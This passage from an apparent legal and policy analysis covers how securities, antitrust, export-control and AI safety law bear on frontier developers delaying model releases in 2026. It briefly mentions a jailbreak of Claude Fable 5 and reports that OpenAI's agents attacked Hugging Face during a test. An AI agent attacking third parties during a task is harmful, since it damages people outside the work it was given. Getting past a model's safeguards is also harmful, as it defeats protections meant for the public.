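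The risk of shareholder suits helps to explain why Anthropic disclosed its training delay in October. Companies can be sued for describing a risk as something that might happen when it already has. In 2018 Alphabet repeated its usual warnings about data security after it had found a flaw that exposed users' data on its Google+ social network. A federal appeals court allowed part of a shareholder suit to proceed, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. If Anthropic had already decided to delay training but warned only that it might one day do so, it would have invited a similar claim.

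Buyers on the stock market can also sue under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, but they have to prove more. They must show that the company knowingly or very recklessly made an important false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Courts often presume reliance for widely traded shares. A company could therefore commit fraud by promising a March release after learning that the model won't be ready, but delaying the model isn't itself fraud. In June 2025, Apple shareholders sued the company for allegedly misleading them about how soon it could deliver new AI features for Siri, its voice assistant.

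Companies can protect themselves by not announcing release dates. They can also attach warnings to their forecasts, which give extra legal protection to forecasts made after a listing but not to those in the listing prospectus. A careful listed developer will therefore tell the public less about its release plans, and outsiders will find it harder to know whether it has delayed a release.

False claims about safety can be just as costly. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the Commission's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to have confidence in the systems' safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A court might consider this too vague for investors to rely on, but the company's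 14-day rule for capabilities research is much more specific. If Anthropic secretly broke that rule and the shares fell when the public found out, investors would have a plausible case.

Shareholders can thus sometimes enforce a safety promise that the public can't, but only if breaking it reduced the share price. The damages go to them, not to anyone the model harmed. The threat of a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to make fewer precise promises. It may be one reason Anthropic played down the dangers of AI in its prospectus, if Mowshowitz is right that it did.

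### Law and money

None of these duties obliges a developer to release a finished model as soon as it can, but a contract might. If a developer promised a cloud company a new model by June in return for $10 billion, and then waited until December, it might lose the money or owe damages. Even then, the directors could decide to break the contract rather than release the model, and the business judgment rule would normally protect that decision too.

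Most pressure from investors does not depend on a legal duty. Anthropic can rely on its founders' votes to keep its board, but it can't use those votes to make anyone provide more money. So when executives claim they owe it to shareholders to release a model, they are more likely to be describing their fundraising plans than a rule a court would enforce.

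## Why competitors cannot simply agree to wait

Directors can lawfully delay a model on their own, but they run a serious legal risk if they ask a rival's directors to do the same. Agreements between competitors to delay products are highly suspect under American and European antitrust law, because companies could use the same kind of agreement to sell worse products at higher prices.

### What counts as an agreement

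The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must show that competitors agreed on something and that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade.

The agreement doesn't have to be written. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager in Texas wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for certain films. His letter named all eight, so each knew who else he had asked. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court accepted that they had conspired, although nobody could prove they had spoken to one another.

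But competitors may watch each other and decide for themselves how to respond. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described this kind of tacit coordination as "not in itself unlawful", and since *Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. Google could therefore delay a Gemini model the day after Anthropic announced a delay, as long as it decided independently and made no promises.

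A lawsuit is now testing whether calls for slower AI progress can amount to an illegal agreement. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on the day of the essay, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported the essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites the July open letter from AI companies' staff. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to each company slowing down on its own.

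Like the cinema manager's letter, Amodei's essay let every developer see who else was being asked. But the replies were much vaguer than the distributors' actions, and Musk even doubted that research would slow. The plaintiffs will probably need evidence that the companies committed to a slower pace, and they may look for it in private talks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for weeks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

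The case is at an early stage. xAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take the dispute to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate xAI (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies agreed on anything.

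### How courts judge the agreement

A few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering their purpose or effects. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might well put a joint pause in this group, because it is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. The court would then not consider the developers' safety evidence, however strong it was.

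Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their good and bad effects on competition. Suppose that the leading developers agree to delay their next models by three months and their customers sue:

1. The customers have to show that the delay substantially harmed competition, for example by keeping prices high.
2. The developers then have to show a benefit to competition, such as more reliable models that more companies are willing to buy.
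3. The customers can reply that the developers could have achieved this with a milder agreement, such as sharing test results while each chose its own release date.

If the developers survive the third step, the court weighs the agreement's harm against its benefit, and they could still lose. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games because sports teams can't compete without some common rules, but it still struck down the limit.

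Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law should treat a safety pause. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. Under this doctrine, courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. The doctrine might cover two developers that built a shared testing centre and agreed not to release a model until the centre had finished testing it. If they agreed only on a release date, the restriction would serve no joint project.

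Lawrence's point about output is stronger for very large accidents. If an accident would lead governments to ban frontier models for a year, a six-week pause that prevented it would leave customers with more AI. But the developers would have to prove that, without the pause, the accident would have happened and led to such a ban.

Wording also matters. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the developers had limited their own options by talking about slowing down. They could have proposed joint safety procedures and let delays result from those. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, also presents joint investment in safety research, with separate decisions about timing, as the better option. Careful wording would help less if emails showed that everyone understood the procedures as a way to delay releases.

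The possible damages are large because customers who win an American antitrust case collect three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a three-month joint pause had cost Anthropic's customers 10% of what they spent in the third quarter of 2026. Their losses would be about $1.7 billion, so Anthropic would owe them about $5 billion, and the court could also make it pay damages owed to its rivals' customers. The damages from a joint pause could therefore exceed the $1.3 billion to $4 billion in sales that Anthropic lost in the earlier example by waiting alone for three months. But the customers would have trouble proving what an unreleased model would have been worth to them, so the actual award might be much smaller, or nothing.

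### Engineers and carmakers

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument similar to the one AI developers would make. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society said price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not examine whether competitive bidding made buildings less safe, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

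Developers who argued that competition makes AI dangerous would face the same reply. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, partly because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the product. But unsafe bridges also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is largely one of scale. A better distinction is that the engineers' rule was permanent and covered every job, while developers could limit a pause to models that failed a specific test.

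A case involving carmakers is closer to a delayed release. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to research the problem together and share patents, and the government alleged that they had used this cooperation to avoid competing. In 1961, it said, they agreed to wait until the 1963 model year before fitting cars sold outside California with a device that cut engine fumes, although they could have done so a year earlier and some had been willing to. They later told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but they fitted them to the 1966 models after the state approved devices made by other companies.

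The carmakers denied the charges and settled the same year, so no court ruled on them. The settlement banned agreements to hold back the equipment and required the companies to license certain patents for free.

The carmakers were accused of delaying a safety feature, whereas AI developers would be delaying a product to make it safer. But a joint safety standard can also limit safety if the companies agree that nobody needs to exceed it. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warned in Clubic that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose developers to a charge of manipulating quality.

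### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control" production or technical development. It also covers concerted practices, in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that European officials have stressed this point about pricing software, and the same rule would apply to release dates. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

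In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. The three companies had not fixed any prices. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the agreement.

Article 101(3) offers a clearer defence than American law. It exempts an agreement that meets four conditions: it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 2000 the Commission used this exemption to let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted both the lower electricity bills and the environmental benefits.

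A short AI pause might satisfy the first condition by making models safer. The developers could argue that the restriction was necessary because none of them could sustain a long wait alone, though Anthropic's separate six-week delay would weaken that argument. They would also have to show that AI customers received enough of the benefit, not only outsiders who avoided being hacked. The fourth condition would be easier to meet if they kept competing on the price of existing models. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they find out whether they were right only if someone challenges them.

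The Commission may be hard to persuade to allow a joint pause. In September 2026 the EU's competition chief defended competition in AI as a way to reduce risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An American exemption wouldn't protect a developer in Europe, so a joint pause that affected European customers would need to comply with both sets of rules.

### From acting alone to a signed pause

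The legal risk increases as a developer gives up more of its freedom to choose its own release date.

| What developers do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone to wait | Very low risk | Very low risk |
| One publicly promises to wait if others do | Low to moderate; rivals' replies could create an agreement | Low to moderate; the promise could be part of a concerted practice |
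| They share safety tests and standards but choose their own dates | Usually low, under the rule of reason | Usually low if the standards are open and voluntary |
| They tell each other their release dates | High | High |
| They hire the same auditor and pause when any of them fails a test | High, with some chance of the rule of reason | High, unless exempt |
| They sign an agreement to pause | Very high; possibly illegal per se | Very high, unless exempt |
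| A law makes all of them pause | None for obeying it | None for obeying an EU law |

In June, Anthropic publicly offered to pause if its rivals did. A company can face legal action for such an offer even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to propose ending a price war with its only rival. Anthropic is in a better legal position because it was taking part in a public debate about government policy and didn't suggest a date or a price.

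Developers that tell each other their release dates take a legal risk. The Justice Department argues that competitors can violate section 1 by sharing information, even if they don't agree on prices, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). If Google knew that OpenAI would release nothing before March, for example, it could safely wait until March too. Even sharing security information may attract criticism. An article on ProMarket, a competition policy blog, describes the alliance of companies that used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for software flaws as a possible breach of section 1.

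Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers stop work on similar models whenever one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four versions of it. A voluntary pause raises little antitrust concern, a contract to pause raises the most, and a legal requirement raises none. In the fourth version, each developer signs a contract only with a shared auditor. An independent auditor with objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

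To trust a joint pause, developers need firm commitments, notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features prove that there was an agreement and what its terms were.

### Lawful ways to coordinate

Companies can jointly ask the government for a rule. Under a doctrine that the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, antitrust law doesn't punish competitors for lobbying, even if the law they want would hurt their rivals. This should protect the July letter and most of Amodei's proposals. It wouldn't protect a joint pause by developers meant to pressure Congress. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had used a similar tactic, collectively refusing to take cases until the city raised their fees.

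Developers with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over the plan. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who then headed the antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department can answer quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. But a letter doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and the department can change its mind.

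The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge such projects under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition, and companies that notify the government of a project are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that much joint safety research could qualify. However, the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it could cover a shared testing centre but not a joint pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions in response to specific dangers.

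Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could let AI developers agree to a pause without a new law. It allows the president, or an official acting for him, to invite companies to make a voluntary agreement in response to a direct threat to national defence. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would work, and officials supervise the companies' meetings. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private lawsuits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August.

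The section was written mainly to get more supplies to the government, so using it to hold products back would be unusual. The administration would also have to want the pause. Business Today reports that President Trump has attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts to slow development.

Congress could remove the problem by requiring developers to pause when a model crosses a certain threshold, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. A court order would have a similar effect. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop five developers from developing or deploying new models until safety measures caught up, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. Four of those developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, also face a lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

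### A real obstacle or an excuse

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

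OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies could discuss safety without an antitrust waiver, and Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, also argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption, according to Mondaq.

These statements mostly concern tests, security threats and other shared safety work, so they don't establish that developers may agree on when to release their models. The government said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq warns that this guidance may not cover the pace of development or release dates. Kanter and Amodei could both be right if Kanter means shared tests and Amodei means limits on speed.

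The government is also partly responsible for the legal uncertainty. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't publish a proper survey. But some state attorneys general have also opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

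Companies have some reason to fear an investigation even if they would win in court. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they reached a deal with California on stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the case five months later without taking action. AI developers that agreed to a slowdown the president opposed could expect similar scrutiny. Subscribers have also sued AI developers, before any of them had announced a joint delay.

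Antitrust law is a poor excuse for refusing to delay a release by a few weeks. Every recorded delay so far was a company's own decision, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not restrict. A developer can also give evaluators access or share most test results without agreeing on a release date with competitors. The law is a much bigger obstacle to a joint pause of six months or a year, in which each developer would want proof that the others had stopped. A company that says antitrust law prevents such a pause could send the Justice Department a detailed plan and publish the answer. If the department rejected the plan, the company would have much better evidence for its claim.

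## Governments that hurry a release and governments that hold it

In 2026 the US government opposed slowing AI down, but it also forced a developer to withdraw a model within days of its release. Officials can punish a developer by refusing to buy from it or its customers, or delay a release through export controls, and they did both to Anthropic.

### The argument about China

Officials who want faster releases mostly argue that delay helps China. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote in June that Trump had been right to treat AI as a global race and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios. On this view, when American developers hold back models, Chinese developers catch up and foreign customers start building on Chinese systems.

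An article in the national security publication War on the Rocks focuses more on the risk of surprise. If businesses and governments can lose access to an American model without warning, they have a reason to move to Chinese models that are nearly as good and cost less. This is a good argument against sudden withdrawals, but a weaker one against a delay that a developer announces in advance while still selling its older models. The argument about China is also stronger against a year's delay, which could use up the American lead, than against a six-week delay.

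Trump has mostly favored speed. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026 he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. None of this obliges a company to release a model, and the government has more direct influence as a customer.

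### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the company's court petition as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The dispute was therefore about how the Pentagon could use a model it already had, not about a delayed release.

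Nolan reports that in February 2026 Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 4 March Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. This label let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Officials had previously used it mostly for suppliers connected to foreign adversaries.

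Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In August a federal court in California struck down the first. It found that the Pentagon had misused the statute and had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second by two votes to one.

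The D.C. Circuit majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model, could update it, and might limit functions the government considered necessary. It did not require proof that the company meant harm. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that officials could now use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with government operations.

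On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until a court or the Pentagon changes the designation, contractors have to keep Claude out of the work it covers.

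The ruling could matter to a developer that delays a model, although the case did not involve a delay. If the Pentagon relied on a model and its developer withheld an important update for three months because of a safety problem, an official could argue that the delay also limits a function the government needs. That argument would be much harder to make about a new model the Pentagon had never used or ordered.

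The government might also try to compel developers. Amodei said in February that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove its safeguards. The Pentagon did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the act could force a company to hand over a model it considers unsafe.

Anthropic has so far withstood the pressure. It kept both restrictions, and its revenue grew by 145% in the quarter after the designation. However, Nolan reports that its prospectus warns that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to postpone purchases or demand more protection in their contracts. A developer that earned much of its money from defence work would have found it harder to refuse.

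### The 30-day review

The same administration was meanwhile designing a way to examine models before release. An early draft of an executive order would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump was due to sign a broad version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

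The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
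3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence. It places the 30 days before a restricted release, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public could wait considerably longer. If the review delayed general release by 30 days, Anthropic would lose roughly $0.4 billion to $1.3 billion in sales, based on the earlier estimate for a three-month delay. It might lose nothing if officials tested the model while the company was still running its own tests.

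### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, which it had released that same week. The review process can't have been the cause, because the agencies had 60 days to design it and only finished at the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

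Under American law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. The directive of 12 June therefore barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

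The letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak mostly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only minor, known flaws, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work, and that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

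Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but the government did not publish evidence that could have shown it was larger. In late June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with the company had "yielded significant progress", and Mythos returned for limited use. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without explaining them. The suspension lasted about 18 days, nearly all of them in the second quarter, so it can't explain much of Anthropic's slower growth in the third.

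OpenAI faced a similar but milder intervention. The White House asked it to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company confirmed that it would first release the model to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the interventions were "hugely bearish", because investors might value developers less if officials could delay their best products.

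The left-leaning Center for American Progress then considered the review process voluntary only in name. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) made almost the same complaint, describing it as a licensing system in disguise and expecting the government to punish companies that stayed out. An article in Just Security points out that the president would need authority from Congress to require permits openly. But he already had export controls, and after June developers invited to take part knew he might use them.

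Large developers agreed to the finished framework in August. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish it, so smaller companies could not learn which models it covered or who got early access. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it allowed developers to share models with other governments. A developer that doesn't know the threshold for coverage has a reason to approach officials early and allow extra time before a launch.

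### What the laws require

Written law is more predictable, but none of the main AI safety laws makes a developer get permission before releasing a model.

| Law | Main duties | Dates | Maximum penalty | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly not, unless the model is also on the EU market |
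| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Yes; the framework must cover it, and developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yes; the framework must cover it |

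In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, and the two other state laws as transparency legislation, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

The European law is the strongest of these. The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk across the EU, and can fine it for refusing. At Anthropic's October 2026 sales rate, a fine of 3% of annual sales would be about $2.4 billion, as much as a long release delay might cost. But the Commission normally acts after a model reaches the market, so the developer still chooses the release date.

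European privacy regulators have already delayed or suspended chatbots. Italy's regulator made OpenAI block ChatGPT there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Google did not release Bard in the EU until that July, four months after its release in the United States and Britain, because the Irish regulator wanted more information about data protection. Both companies kept offering their products elsewhere.

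Under California's SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it releases a model without the safeguards that the framework it filed says such a model must have. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated High for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI disputed that reading, which shows that a developer's legal duty can depend on how it worded its framework.

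A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the important changes and its reasons within 30 days. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary, so breaking that policy doesn't automatically break the law.

The fines are also tiny compared with sales. At its October rate, Anthropic earned $1 million about every six and a half minutes. New York's legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The final amendments removed the ban and cut the fines. The state laws are therefore more useful for exposing a developer's broken promise than for making it delay a release.

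### The accord and the Federal Trade Commission

The one-page White House accord of 29 September relies on companies to police themselves. Six companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside auditors and have independent board committees review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with the June order, under which government officials examine the models.

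At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who found a serious fault could give executives a good reason to delay a release, but the accord doesn't let the auditor or anyone in government stop one.

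Companies could still face legal trouble for breaking these promises. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and a false claim about safety controls could count as deception. In September an official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell regulators and Congress.

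An FTC case would probably come too late to affect a particular release, since the agency's investigations often take years. But its orders can be severe. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after the company's system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. A developer under a similar order would lose far more time than it saved by skipping a few weeks of tests.

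### Amodei's proposals

Amodei wants Congress to replace these informal arrangements with mandatory testing. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which a government agency must certify. Under his plan, models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would be independently tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism.

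Anthropic objected to the procedure behind the Fable 5 directive. It accepted that officials should be able to stop an unsafe model, but wanted a law with published standards and technical evidence. Under such a law, every developer above the threshold would face the same tests, so a cautious company would lose less to its rivals by waiting, though start-ups might struggle to pay for the testing.

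Johnson reports that in his November essay, Amodei went beyond blocking releases and suggested that Congress either limit the computing power developers can use for AI research or let the government pause training until safeguards are ready. He preferred the pause. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a federal body that tests AI models, could decide when a pause was needed.

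CAISI isn't ready for that job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director. It has also stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked it to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If it had to examine every frontier model with its current staff, developers might wait months for someone to be free to run the tests. Closer ties to the White House would also make it harder to show that a decision to hold back one company's model wasn't political.

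### Who pays for the harm

A developer can also weigh a delay against the damages it might have to pay for releasing too soon. Ignoring other benefits, waiting makes financial sense if

(p₁ − p₂) × H × s > C

where p₁ is the chance of an accident if the developer releases now, p₂ is the chance if it waits, H is the harm, s is the share of the harm it expects to pay for, and C is what the delay costs it.

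Suppose a three-month wait would cut the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack from 3% to 1%, reducing the expected harm by $2 billion. If courts would make the developer pay for all the harm, waiting is worthwhile when the lost profit is $1.3 billion but not when it is $4 billion. If the developer expects to pay only a tenth, waiting saves it $0.2 billion, so it has no financial reason to wait in either case. Clearer liability can therefore lengthen a delay without any official choosing a release date.

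The share could easily be small. In an American negligence case, the injured person must prove that the developer did not take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the developer would argue that the criminals caused the damage. It would have a weaker defence if its own agents carried out the attack during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Since that attack happened before any release, delaying the release would not have avoided the liability.

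In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had squeezed months of safety testing into a week so it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. Such claims make internal records valuable to both sides, and a company that delayed a model and tested it properly can use its records to show it took care.

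A revised EU directive will make it easier to claim compensation for death, injury or property damage caused by defective software, because people won't have to prove that its maker was careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover a business's own losses, so it would do little for a company that hackers had shut down.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters. Anthropic's cash would cover less than a quarter of a $1 trillion loss, and insurers might be unable to cover the rest. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* that insurance can only supplement clear rules about who is liable. Weil has separately proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, so that a developer pays while it still has the money.

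### The balance at the end of 2026

Governments now give a developer more reason to wait a few weeks than to hurry, at least if its model is good at hacking. The federal government's two clearest interventions in model releases, over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both slowed them down. A company that releases a model while officials still have doubts risks having to withdraw it from customers who have started to depend on it, which could be worse for business than launching a month late.

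Governments give much less support to a long delay. A developer that held a model back for six months would have no guarantee that its rivals must do the same, since the state laws mostly require disclosure and the federal review lasts up to 30 days. The developer might also anger an administration that has shown it will punish a supplier. Neither the June order nor the export directive covered training, so a training delay like Anthropic's remains almost entirely the company's own choice.

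Congress may become more willing to intervene. Johnson reports that the Democrats won a House majority in November, when many voters turned against AI and data centres, and that their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had called AI regulation a top priority. WilmerHale expects Congress and newly elected state attorneys general to conduct more investigations from early 2027. Hearings and subpoenas don't need the president's approval, but a law imposing a pause would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Developers therefore probably can't count on such a law before his term ends in January 2029.

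## How staff who can leave change the cost of waiting

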